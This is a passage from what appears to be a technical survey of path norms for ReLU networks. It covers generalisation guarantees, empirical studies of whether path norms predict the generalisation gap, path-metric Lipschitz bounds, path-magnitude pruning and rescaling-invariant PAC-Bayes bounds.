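
Yu also proves that the penalty sets a minimum error. The two-layer case takes only a few lines. Suppose training has reached a local minimum with path norm N > 0. Multiplying the output weights by t multiplies both the outputs and the path norm by t, so the derivative of the penalised loss with respect to t must be zero at t = 1:

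(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) f(xᵢ) = λN.

If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, no output is larger than N. Without noise, the left side is then at most N times the root-mean-square error on the training inputs, so this error is at least λ. With noise, it is at least λ − ξ, where ξ is the strongest average correlation between the noise and any network with a path norm of 1. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, λₙ is 0.063, so a network trained on noiseless labels with this penalty has a root-mean-square training error of at least 0.063, unless it outputs zero everywhere.

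In Yu's account of double descent, λ grows as narrow networks get wider, so the minimum error rises too. Once λ exceeds ξ, Yu can bound the error without a term for fitting noise. The ratio of the peak error to the final error grows without limit as the number of examples increases.

### Deeper networks

E and Wojtowytsch extend the function norm to deeper networks one layer at a time. They start with linear functions, whose norm is the sum of the absolute weights, including the bias. A function at each later layer is a mixture of ReLUs applied to functions from the previous layer with norm at most 1, and its norm is the smallest total weight of any such mixture that represents it. Every finite network is in the space for its depth, with a norm no larger than its ℓ1 path norm.

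A second hidden layer lets the network represent functions that one layer cannot. If r is the distance from the origin, the distance to the sphere of radius 1 centred at the origin is max(r − 1, 0) + max(1 − r, 0). The first layer can compute r and the second can compute the two max terms, so the norm of this function is at most four times that of r.

However, the approximation may need many more weights. Sampling as before gives every unit its own set of units in the layer below, so a network with L hidden layers needs about H^(2L−1) weights for an error proportional to 1/√H. Halving the root-mean-square error takes four times as many weights with one hidden layer, 64 times as many with two and 1,024 times as many with three. E and Wojtowytsch call this a curse of depth and left open whether a better construction exists. Yu has since answered the question with a sharp rate.

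Their guarantee for penalised deep networks again has an approximation term and an estimation term. The estimation term includes a factor of 2^L, which the square-root bound from the previous section avoids. For networks with skip connections, *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks* (2019) proves a similar guarantee, using a path norm that gives more weight to paths that pass through more ReLUs.

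### If training does not find the minimiser

The guarantees concern the network with the lowest penalised loss, which gradient descent may not find. The proof for two-layer networks only requires the trained network's penalised loss to be no higher than that of the network sampled from the target. If it is higher by Δ, the bound on the squared error rises by 2Δ. In practice we cannot measure Δ, because constructing the sampled network requires knowing the target.

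Under the usual cryptographic assumption, no efficient training algorithm can find the minimum for every target. The number of examples in the guarantee grows only with ν² and log D, so such an algorithm could efficiently learn the intersections of half-spaces that Neyshabur and colleagues used in their 2015 hardness proof, which the assumption rules out.

E and colleagues call the need for a penalty the most unsatisfactory part of their result, because practitioners usually train without one. To see what the penalty changes, they trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on two-class versions of MNIST (digits 0–4 against 5–9) and CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes against cars). They set λ to a tenth of λₙ.

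| Data | Test accuracy without penalty | Test accuracy with penalty | Path norm/√n without penalty | Path norm/√n with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 examples | 84.5% | 86.9% | 58 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 examples | 70.5% | 72.0% | 507 | 0.43 |
| MNIST, 60,000 examples | 98.8% | 97.8% | 58 | 0.27 |
| MNIST, 100 examples | 78.7% | 74.9% | 162 | 0.41 |

The penalty reduced the path norm by a factor of 200 to 1,200 while accuracy stayed similar, improving on CIFAR-10 and falling on MNIST. E and colleagues also found that it made the results less sensitive to the scale of the initial weights. They treat the last two columns as bounds on the generalisation gap, but the proof multiplies these numbers by about 15 for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10. Even with the penalty, this makes the bounds on the full datasets about 4 and 2, although the loss cannot exceed 0.5.

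E and Wojtowytsch cite a theorem that gives a partial result for training without a penalty. In an infinitely wide two-layer network trained in very small steps, the function norm grows more slowly than the training time, so stopping early would keep the norm moderate. The theorem assumes that the path norm of the initial weights stays bounded as the network gets wider, but under ordinary initialisation it grows like √H. Much of a wide network's path norm can therefore come from random weights that contribute almost nothing to the function.

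### Measuring the change from initialisation

Lei and Xie remove most of this contribution in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*. For a network with one output, they define

κ = Σⱼ |aⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖₂,

where aⱼ is the outgoing weight of hidden unit j, and wⱼ⁰ and wⱼ are its incoming weights before and after training. If the inputs have length 1, their bound on the gap contains κ/√n and a second term for what the output layer could fit using the initial hidden units alone. Under a standard initialisation, that term does not grow with the width if the output weights stay the same size overall. The whole bound depends on the width only through logarithms.

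Earlier bounds of this type used the product of the Frobenius norm of the change and the Frobenius norm of the output weights. If all outgoing weights are 1/√H and training moves only one hidden unit, κ is √H times smaller than that product, or 512 times smaller for 262,144 units.

The new measure is no longer invariant to rescaling. If unit A of the small network started with incoming weights (1, 1) and ended with (1, 2), its outgoing weight of 2 gives it a contribution of 2 · 1 = 2 to κ. Rescaling the unit by 10 changes its incoming weights to (10, 20) and its outgoing weight to 0.2, so its contribution becomes 0.2 · √(9² + 19²) ≈ 4.2, although the function is the same. This matters less for networks taken straight from training, because they have not been rescaled.

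Lei and Xie tested the bound on networks trained by SGD, without a penalty, to tell ones from sevens in MNIST (13,007 images) and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). The widest network had 262,144 hidden units and about 269 million weights. They report bounds below 1 for these overparameterised networks. However, the tasks are easy, and a bound on the error rate has to be below 0.5 to be useful, because guessing between two equally common classes is wrong half the time.

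They also prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of their networks, whose output weights and change in hidden weights both have limited Frobenius norms. It matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so a much tighter guarantee would need more information about the trained network than these two limits.

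## Testing whether the path norm predicts generalisation

For ResNet-18, the path-norm bound on the generalisation gap is about 10²⁹, far too large to be informative. The path norm could still be useful for ranking networks. If two networks have gaps of 5 and 8 percentage points, bounds of 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ respectively rank them correctly. That ranking is enough for someone choosing between trained networks with no spare data to test them on.

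A fair test needs many networks, since a random guess puts three networks in the right order one time in six. It should compute the path norm from only the weights and the training data, and the networks should fit that data about equally well. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) noticed that stopping training after a fixed number of steps left some networks fitting the data more closely than others, so the training loss alone could predict the generalisation gap. The test should also change one training setting at a time, because otherwise a measure can do well just by tracking a single influential setting, such as depth.

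### True labels against random labels

In an early, simpler test, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2017) trained a VGG image classifier on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, once with true labels and once with random ones. Every network reached zero training error, but networks that memorise random labels have a much larger gap between training and test error, so a good measure of generalisation should be larger for them. It should also grow faster for them as the number of training images increases, because the network has to memorise each new random label separately.

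They divided each norm by the margin before comparing them. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its scores. Its norm then depends mostly on when training stops, and dividing by the margin cancels this effect. They defined the training set's margin as the fifth percentile of its images' margins.

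The ℓ1 and ℓ2 path norms, and measures built from the layers' Frobenius and spectral norms, were all larger for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true labels. The difference grew with the number of training images and was clearest for the ℓ2 path norm and the Frobenius measure.

This test is too easy to be very informative. The two kinds of network differ enormously, every measure passed, and in practice nobody choosing between networks needs to identify one trained on random labels. A harder test would be whether networks can still fit random labels when their path norm is limited, which Gonon and colleagues describe as an open question.

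### Seven settings, one at a time

Jiang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations of seven training settings with three values each. The networks resembled Network-in-Network, a design that mixes 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters. Training stopped when the cross-entropy reached 0.01. Repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks and gave similar results. All the networks used batch normalisation, which Jiang and colleagues merged into the weights before computing any measure.

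*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* tested about 40 measures on how well each one ordered pairs of networks by generalisation gap. Each measure's score was Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is the share of pairs it put in the right order minus the share it put in the wrong order. τ runs from −1 to 1, and a random measure scores about 0. The path norm scored 0.373 over all pairs, so it ordered about 69% of them correctly.

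That score means little by itself. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical measure would score 0.362 if it tracked depth perfectly and guessed at random between networks of equal depth.

Their second score deals with this. For each of the seven settings, they computed τ within every group of three networks that differed only in that setting, and averaged the results. They then averaged over the settings. The depth-only measure drops to 0.11 because it can do well on only one of the seven settings, while the path norm scores 0.311.

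| Setting changed | Path norm | Rule of thumb | Best sharpness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.252 | 0.652 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | 0.270 | 0.969 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | 0.049 | 0.733 | 0.762 |
| Depth | 0.934 | 0.909 | 0.824 |
| Optimiser | 0.153 | −0.055 | 0.297 |
| Weight decay | 0.338 | 0.735 | 0.741 |
| Width | 0.178 | 0.171 | 0.269 |

The rules of thumb involve no measurement and only assume that smaller batches, more dropout, more weight decay, higher learning rates and deeper or wider networks all give smaller gaps, and that momentum SGD beats Adam, which beats a similar optimiser called RMSProp. Someone who followed them would average 0.588 over the seven settings, nearly twice the path norm's score. The path norm beat the rule for the optimiser and barely beat the rules for depth and width. For the learning rate, it was hardly better than chance.

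Depth contributes a lot to the path norm's average, which falls to 0.21 over the other six settings. Another of Jiang and colleagues' tests supports this. They calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the order of two networks by a measure tells us about the order of their gaps when we already know certain settings. The path norm scores 0.131 if we know the learning rates, but only 0.032 if we know the depths.

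The path norm still did much better than the other norms. The Frobenius norm of the weights averaged 0.052, and a bound built from spectral norms averaged −0.434, so it usually ranked networks the wrong way round. The best sharpness measure, based on how far the weights can move before the training error rises, averaged 0.516. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true gaps with random noise added. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points gave an average of 0.487, and 5 points gave 0.256. The path norm therefore ranks networks about as well as knowing each network's gap to within a few points would.

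### The worst case

An average of 0.311 could come from a measure that is right slightly more than half the time in every situation, or from one that does very well in some situations and fails completely in others. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue that a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its weakest part, so they looked for the worst failures.

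They trained similar networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with five learning rates, five depths, five widths and four training-set sizes. They trained each of the 1,000 combinations ten times with different random seeds, using momentum SGD without dropout or weight decay. The 24 measures included the ℓ2 path norm divided by √m, where m is the number of training images.

Suppose two hyperparameter combinations differ only in depth, and ten networks are trained with each. Pairing each network from one group with each from the other gives 100 pairs. The sign error is the share of these pairs that a measure ranks in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose generalisation gaps clearly differ. Random guessing gives a sign error of 0.5 on average. An average rank correlation of 0.311, like the path norm's in the earlier study, corresponds to a sign error of about 0.34.

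Dziugaite and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the difference in test error was too small to detect with 10,000 test images. This left 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between widths, because the wider networks generalised about as well as the narrower ones.

All 24 measures, including the path norm, had a worst-case sign error of 1, meaning that each got every pair wrong in at least one comparison. This is a harsh test, because one bad comparison among thousands is enough to produce that score. But the worst case matters to someone comparing two particular networks, because a measure that does well on average can still be wrong about those two.

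On average, the path norm was one of the better measures. It was also among the best in a second test, in which Dziugaite and colleagues fitted one straight line per measure to predict the size of the generalisation gap and looked at the largest errors. When they used only the SVHN networks, the path norm made no sign errors on changes of depth. On CIFAR-10, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, although the path norm had scored 0.934 for depth on CIFAR-10 in the earlier study.

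### A study with the opposite sign

In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021), networks with a larger ℓ2 path norm tended to have a lower error on data that differed in kind from their training data, such as digits rotated by new angles. The supplement lists the rank correlation of about 40 measures with this error. The path norm's correlation appears there as 0.39, which looks like support for the path norm, but the researchers had flipped the sign of every measure whose correlation was negative, including the path norm.

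This study differs from the others in ways that could explain the sign. It used data from a new source, which no path-norm guarantee covers. It also looked at test error rather than the gap, and its networks were not equally good on the original kind of data. Error on the original data had a rank correlation of 0.71 with error on the new data. A network that has hardly learned anything may well have a small path norm and a high error on both kinds of data, which would produce the opposite sign even if the path norm tracked the gap perfectly. This explanation is plausible, but the supplement does not test it.

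### Changing only the optimiser

Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures are fragile, because small changes to the training procedure can change them greatly while barely affecting the network's performance. They take the path norm as their main example because many consider it the strongest norm-based measure.

The researchers trained ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images without early stopping. Their measure is the ℓ2 path norm divided by √n, where n is the number of images. They then changed only the optimiser or its learning rate.

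| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm divided by √n, as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 10⁵ and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | Near 10⁻¹, with no consistent direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | Starts between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and falls by four orders of magnitude |

The measure drops by a factor of up to a million between the first two rows. Zhang and Louis report that the changes barely affected the test error. Dividing the measure by the margin did not help, since the resulting curves moved in the same way.

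The path norm also kept changing after the networks reached 100% training accuracy. With SGD, they reached it after about 27 epochs, and the path norm then slowly declined from about 500. With Adam at the same learning rate, they took about 114 epochs, and the path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 and was still rising after they reached 100%.

Label noise also gave contradictory results. Zhang and Louis trained on 10,000 images with a growing share of wrong labels, which raises the test error. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10⁴ and 10⁵ and fell as they corrupted more labels. At a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose with more label noise. The 2017 experiment with random labels showed only the increase, but it did not compare training recipes.

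In another test, they shuffled the pixels of MNIST images separately for the training set and the test set, so that nothing a network learned from one could help with the other. Fully connected networks then had a test error of about 50%, near random guessing on this task. Their path norms ranged from 0.105 to 6.632, depending on the optimiser and the stopping rule. Some of these networks had a smaller path norm than networks with a test error of 3% on unshuffled images.

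Zhang and Louis suggest why the optimiser might matter so much by analogy with linear regression, where theory can answer the question. When there are more weights than examples, many solutions fit the data exactly, and different training methods pick different ones. Suppose the method picks the solution with the smallest ℓp norm, for p between 1 and 2, and we measure that solution's ℓr norm. As the data grow, the ℓr norm keeps changing in one direction if r < 2(p − 1), and levels off if r > 2(p − 1). For the ℓ1 norm, the first case applies when p = 2 and the second when p = 1.25. The same norm can therefore follow different curves depending on which solution training finds, though it is a guess that this explains ResNet-50.

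One objection is that a good measure should depend on the optimiser, because different optimisers find different functions. Zhang and Louis accept this, but reply that the measure should then change with the test error. Two networks with the same test error can still make different mistakes, and no theorem requires their path norms to agree, since a bound only has to be above the generalisation gap. The path norm can therefore still be a basis for bounds, but it cannot be used to compare training recipes when its value differs a million-fold between equally good networks.

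Stability alone is not enough either. The number of weights doesn't depend on the optimiser, yet in Jiang and colleagues' study it ranked networks of different depths almost exactly backwards. Zhang and Louis prefer a bound based on the probability that random weights happen to fit the training data. On MNIST, the bound rose from 0.142 to 0.532 when they shuffled the pixels separately, as it should. But it doesn't depend on the training method, so it can't help with choosing between optimisers.

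### Normalisation layers

Part of the fragility may come from how Zhang and Louis computed the path norm. Batch normalisation adds a second way to rescale weights without changing the network's output. If we multiply the weights into a normalised unit by 10, the standard deviation that the layer stores also becomes ten times larger, and the division cancels the change. Unlike neuron rescaling, this leaves the outgoing weights unchanged. The path norm is invariant to it only if we merge the normalisation into the weights first.

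Hidden unit A of the small network has incoming weights 1 and 2. Suppose that a normalisation layer divides its input by a stored value of 3 and does nothing else. The merged weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and their squares sum to 0.56. If we multiply the incoming weights by 10, the stored value becomes 30 and the merged weights do not change. A program that squares the original weights but not the stored value gets (1 + 4)/3 ≈ 1.67 before the change and (100 + 400)/30 ≈ 16.7 after it.

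The longest paths through ResNet-50 pass through 49 normalised layers. If the squared weights of all these layers doubled during training, the network would compute exactly the same function, but the contribution of those paths to the squared norm would grow by a factor of 2⁴⁹, and the unmerged path norm by a factor of up to about 24 million.

Zhang and Louis's definition of the path norm doesn't mention merging, although they refer readers to Dziugaite and colleagues, who did merge, for implementation details. Another of Zhang and Louis's experiments suggests that they skipped this step. They prove that, in networks whose function does not depend on the scale of the weights, training with an exponentially growing learning rate and suitably adjusted weight decay gives the same function at every step as training with a fixed learning rate, but makes the weights grow exponentially. When they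 tried this on a fully connected network with normalisation after every hidden layer, the path norm rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error barely changed. With batch normalisation, this could not happen to a merged path norm, because the merged weights would be the same in both cases.

The drift after 100% training accuracy also fits this suspicion. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam keeps enlarging the scores, but that would raise the path norm and the margin by the same factor, and their ratio also rose. Growing weights in unmerged layers would raise the path norm without changing the margin.

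The million-fold swing may still be real. Gonon and colleagues found an ℓ2 path norm of 2.0 × 10⁸ for a pretrained ResNet-50, which is about 1.8 × 10⁵ after division by √n for ImageNet, so merged networks can reach values of this size. Repeating the experiment with merged layers would take little effort and would settle the matter.

### Why the studies disagree

Zhang and Louis also computed an instability score that shows where the path norm is most and least reliable. They trained networks with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They then took pairs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point, and recorded the factor by which a measure typically differed within a pair. These factors, for the path norm, follow from their median scores:

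| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

DenseNet-121 is a deep classifier in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers. The path norm is far more stable for Network-in-Network, which Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues used, than for the two deeper networks. This explains much of the disagreement, because the favourable results come from small networks without skip connections and the most alarming ones come from a network with 50 layers. The typical factors are also much smaller than a million, partly because these runs stopped as soon as the networks fitted the training data.

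The results on depth may conflict for several reasons. Jiang and colleagues compared networks with two, four and eight blocks of layers, and most of their networks used dropout. Dziugaite and colleagues compared networks with two to six blocks and no dropout, and their smaller CIFAR-10 networks overfitted badly. The two groups studied different populations of networks, so the effect of depth on the generalisation gap may have differed between them.

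More strangely, the path norm in the first result fell as networks got deeper. In theory, we would expect the opposite, since the ℓ1 path norm usually grows quickly with depth. But the studies used the ℓ2 path norm, which can behave differently. Suppose every unit has 100 incoming weights of size 0.08. Their absolute values add up to 8, so each extra layer multiplies the ℓ1 path norm by 8. Their squares add up to 0.64, so each extra layer multiplies the ℓ2 path norm by √0.64 = 0.8.

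In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues stated the guarantee for the ℓ2 path norm with a factor of four times the width for every layer. The later studies left these factors out. Jiang and colleagues' narrowest networks had 192 filters per layer and three layers per block, so restoring the factors would multiply the squared measure by at least 768³, or about 450 million, for each extra block. The measure would then almost certainly rank deeper networks as worse. The theorems therefore don't cover the version of the measure that predicted the effect of depth.

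Average pooling may also have helped the path norm predict generalisation. These networks end by averaging over all remaining image positions, about 64 after two blocks and one after eight. A program that squares the stored weights but not the pooling weights makes the ℓ2 path norm about eight times too large for the two-block networks and leaves it correct for the eight-block networks. That error would make the path norms of the deeper networks relatively smaller, and those networks also had smaller generalisation gaps.

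### Correlation and cause

Even if the path norm ranked networks perfectly by generalisation gap, lowering it might not improve a network. A higher learning rate, for instance, might reduce both the path norm and the gap without the lower norm causing the smaller gap. Jiang and colleagues tried to rule this out with conditional tests, but they could only account for two settings at a time.

Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which a norm tracks the error without causing it. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. If the classes are far apart, it needs only small weights and also makes few errors on new data, so the size of its weights predicts its error. But multiplying the weights by 10 after training changes no predictions, so the error stays the same.

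The path norm has the same weakness. In an earlier example, adding two hidden units that cancel each other raised the small network's path norm from 10 to 30 without changing its function. But penalising the path norm during training can change which function the network learns, and we can only find out by experiment whether the new function is better.

Such experiments are also hard to interpret, as Jiang and colleagues explain. A penalty can make the loss harder to minimise, so a poor result may reflect failed optimisation. Ordinary training may already favour small norms, in which case an explicit penalty adds little even if small norms are what makes networks generalise. Still, in E and colleagues' experiments on two-layer networks, a penalty that cut the path norm at least 200-fold raised test accuracy slightly on one dataset and lowered it slightly on the other. If the path norm determined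 the generalisation gap, a change of that size should have had a larger and more consistent effect.

### Judging a claim

Anyone who reads that the path norm predicts generalisation can check the following points.

- Find out which quantity the researchers computed. It may be the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 path norm, with or without the margin and the number of examples, or a sum of logarithms of layer norms under the same name.
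- If the networks have batch normalisation, look for a statement that the researchers merged it first. To test their code, multiply one normalised unit's incoming weights, bias, stored mean and stored standard deviation by 10. The result should not change.
- Check that all the networks reached a similar training loss and that the outcome is the gap on data from the same source.
- Compare the score with that of a measure that only tracks depth, and with the obvious rules of thumb.
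- Look for more than one optimiser and more than one architecture, and for the worst comparison as well as the average.
- Check the sign of the correlation before any adjustment.
- If the claim is that a smaller path norm makes networks better, look for an experiment that made it smaller.

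## Using the path vector to compare, prune and certify networks

The path norm is a single number, so it leaves out most of the information in the path vector. If we change the outgoing weight of B in the small network from −1 to 1, the path vector changes from (2, 4, −3, 1) to (2, 4, 3, −1) and the output for the input (1, 1) rises from 4 to 8, but the ℓ1 path norm is still 10. Theorists have therefore used the whole vector to compare networks, remove weights from them and prove facts about them.

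### Which paths are on

A path is on for a given input if every ReLU along it has a positive output. Its activation is then 1, and otherwise it is 0. If the path goes through a max-pooling unit, it must also come from the input that wins there. Gonon and colleagues proved in 2023 that the output of a network with one output unit is

f(x) = Σ over paths p of Φ_p(w) · a_p(w, x) · x_p,

where Φ_p(w) is the path product, a_p(w, x) is the activation and x_p is the input number that the path starts from, or 1 if it starts from a bias. With several outputs, the same formula holds for each one, using the paths that end there.

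For the input (−1, 1), hidden unit A receives −1 + 2 = 1 and is on, while B receives −3 − 1 = −4 and is off.

| Path | Product | Activation | Input | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input, A, output | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Second input, A, output | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| First input, B, output | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Second input, B, output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2. Running the network directly gives the same answer, since A outputs 1 and its outgoing weight is 2.

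The activations depend on the weights as well as the input, so the output is not simply a linear function of the path vector. But a small enough change in the weights usually switches no ReLU on or off. More precisely, Verbockhaven states that for almost any weights, the outputs on an entire finite dataset depend linearly on the path vector under small enough changes to the weights.

The path vector alone does not determine the function. A hidden unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 computes max(x, 0). If both weights are −1, the unit computes −max(−x, 0), which is zero for positive x and equal to x for negative x. In both cases, the only path product is 1. To recover the function, we also need the signs of the weights, because they determine which inputs activate the unit.

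### Bounding the difference between two networks

Suppose we round or delete some of a network's weights and want to know how much its outputs can change. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, proved that for two networks with the same architecture and weights w and w′,

‖f_w(x) − f_w′(x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖_∞, 1) · ‖Φ(w) − Φ(w′)‖₁.

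Here ‖x‖_∞ is the largest absolute value in the input x. The left side sums the absolute differences between the two networks' outputs, and the last factor, the ℓ1 path-metric, sums the absolute differences between their path products. The architecture can include pooling, skip connections and merged batch normalisation, but not attention.

No weight may be positive in one network and negative in the other, though it may be zero in either. This condition is needed because the path-metric between the two single-unit networks above is zero, but they compute different functions.

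The proof moves the weights gradually from w to w′ and tracks the change in the output. Between two moments when a ReLU switches, the activations are constant, so the output changes by at most ‖x‖_∞ (or 1, for bias paths) times the total change in the path products. The output is continuous in the weights, so it doesn't jump when a ReLU switches. The remaining difficulty is that the total change in the path products along the way may exceed the distance between their start and end values.

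Moving each weight in a straight line can cause this. If a unit's incoming weight goes from 1 to 4 while its outgoing weight goes from 4 to 1, both weights are 2.5 halfway, and the product rises from 4 to 6.25 before falling back to 4. Gonon and colleagues instead move the logarithm of each weight's size at a constant rate. Halfway, both weights are then 2, and the product stays at 4 throughout. In general, every path product moves in only one direction, so the distance it travels equals the difference between its end points.

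Earlier bounds used the largest difference between corresponding weights. For a fully connected network with L layers of weights, at most W units per layer and layer norms of at most R, such a bound is

(W‖x‖_∞ + 1) · W · L² · R^(L−1) · (largest difference between weights).

The small network computes the same function as its rescaled version, in which A's incoming weights are 10 and 20 and its outgoing weight is 0.2. Their path-metric is zero, but with W = 2, L = 2, R = 30 and inputs of at most 1, the older bound on the difference between their outputs is 3 · 2 · 4 · 30 · 18 = 12,960.

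### Computing the path-metric in two passes

The path vector is too long to write out, so we need a shortcut for the path-metric too. The difference between the two path norms never exceeds the path-metric. The two are equal if every path product of one network is at least as large, in absolute value, as the corresponding product of the other. This holds if the second network comes from the first by deleting weights or by rounding them all towards zero. The path-metric is then

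‖Φ(w)‖₁ − ‖Φ(w′)‖₁,

which takes one forward pass for each network. Gonon and colleagues timed the path-norm calculation at 15 milliseconds for a ResNet-18 on a data-centre GPU.

Deleting the weight −1 from the second input to B, for example, lowers the ℓ1 path norm of the small network from 10 to 9, so the output can change by at most 1 when the inputs lie between −1 and 1. At the input (1, −1), the output changes by exactly 1, from −4 to −3.

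The shortcut fails if some weights grow and others shrink, as they do when we round to the nearest value. If A's incoming weights change from 1 and 2 to 2 and 1, both networks have a path norm of 10, but their path-metric is 4. We can still get an upper limit with a third pass, on a network in which each weight is the smaller of the two corresponding weights in absolute value. The path-metric is at most the sum of the drops in path norm from each original network to this one. Here A's incoming weights become 1 and 1, the path norm is 8, and the limit is 2 + 2 = 4, which happens to be exact.

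### Pruning by path products

The usual way to prune a network is to delete its smallest weights. Gonon and colleagues propose ranking each weight by how much deleting it changes the path vector. This score, the path-magnitude, is the sum of the absolute products of all paths that use the weight. It equals the weight times the derivative of the ℓ1 path norm with respect to that weight, so one forward and one backward pass give the scores of all weights.

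| Weight | Absolute value | Absolute value after scaling A by 10 | Path-magnitude, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to A | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Second input to A | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| First input to B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second input to B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A to output | 2 | 0.2 | 6 |
| B to output | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In the rescaled network, the weight from A to the output is the smallest but has the highest path-magnitude. Deleting it disconnects A and changes the output for (1, 1) from 4 to −2. Pruning by path-magnitude instead deletes the weight on B's second input, which changes the output from 4 to 3.

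If we delete several weights, the output changes by at most the sum of their path-magnitudes times max(‖x‖_∞, 1). This sum can count a path several times if the path uses more than one of the deleted weights.

To test the method, Gonon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and deleted a share of its weights all at once. They then reset and retrained the remaining weights as in their earlier pruning experiment. In a second version, they rescaled the trained network before pruning, multiplying each channel of one convolutional layer in a block by 1, 128 or 4,096, chosen at random, and dividing the next layer's weights to match. The unpruned network had a test accuracy of 67.7%.

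| Weights deleted | Path-magnitude, with or without rescaling | Smallest weights | Smallest weights after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| 40% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 15.8% |

On the network as trained, path-magnitude pruning was 0.2 to 0.5 points less accurate than pruning by weight size at every level, although Gonon and colleagues describe the two methods as equally accurate. It was much more accurate only after a rescaling that nobody would apply in practice. The method therefore protects against badly scaled weights, but there is no evidence that it prunes ordinary networks better. Computing the path-magnitudes of a ResNet-18 takes 32 milliseconds, against 3.2 for reading off the sizes of the weights, though both times are negligible next to retraining.

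The guarantee behind the ranking is too loose to be useful for a network this large. A ResNet-18 has a path norm of about 10³⁰, and deleting a fifth of its weights removes most of it, so the bound on the change in the outputs is also around 10³⁰. Path-magnitude is therefore a heuristic for ranking weights here, justified only by the experiment.

An older criterion, Optimal Brain Damage, estimates how much the training loss would rise if we deleted each weight. Gonon and colleagues prove that its exact scores are also rescaling-invariant. The exact scores take too much computation, however, and the usual random estimate changes under rescaling. Unlike path-magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage uses the training data, which may be an advantage if the data are available. Gonon and colleagues did not include it in their accuracy experiment.

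### PAC-Bayes bounds after rescaling

Rescaling also distorts PAC-Bayes bounds, as the example with one hidden ReLU showed in the first section. Write P for the distribution over weights fixed before seeing the data (the prior) and Q for the one chosen afterwards (the posterior), which is usually centred on the trained weights. The bound covers networks with weights drawn at random from Q. With n examples and a loss between 0 and 1, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

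average test loss ≤ average training loss + t/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/t,

where t is a positive number chosen in advance. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P, and it is zero if they are the same. For the best t, the last two terms add up to √((KL + log(1/δ))/(2n)), so dividing KL by four roughly halves them.

Rouchouse and colleagues asked in 2025 whether removing the rescaling ambiguity can make these bounds tighter. They start from the data-processing inequality, under which applying the same function to draws from P and from Q cannot increase the KL divergence between the two distributions. We can therefore replace each set of weights by its path vector and signs, which still determine the network's function, and the resulting bound is at least as tight.

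Nobody knows how to calculate this divergence for a real network. Even if the weights are independent and normally distributed, their products along a path are not normally distributed, and products that share a weight are not independent. Rouchouse and colleagues instead work with the weights, and look for the rescaling of the hidden units that makes the KL divergence between the weight distributions as small as possible. Rescaling the random weights doesn't change the distribution of the functions they compute, so the bound still holds. The minimised divergence lies between the divergence of the path vectors and the original divergence of the weights.

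If P is a normal distribution centred on zero, the problem has a unique solution. The algorithm uses an explicit formula to set each hidden unit's factor in turn to the best value given the others, and repeats until the factors settle. It provably converges to the solution from any starting point.

Rescaling lowers the KL because it widens the spread of a unit's many incoming weights and narrows that of only a few outgoing ones. In the MNIST experiments, each weight had a standard deviation of 1 under the prior and 0.03 under the posterior. This mismatch alone adds about 3 to the KL for every weight, even one whose average has not moved. A hidden unit with 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights therefore adds about 2,390. If we multiply its incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the incoming weights have a standard deviation of 0.3 and add only 0.75 each, while the outgoing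 weights add 5.3 each. The total is then about 640, almost four times smaller. Moving the averages away from zero offsets a little of this gain.

Rouchouse and colleagues tested the method on fully connected networks for MNIST with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with about 5.2 million weights and 86% test accuracy. Rescaling typically reduced the KL divergence to about a quarter of its original value and halved the bounds, bringing some from above 1 to below 1.

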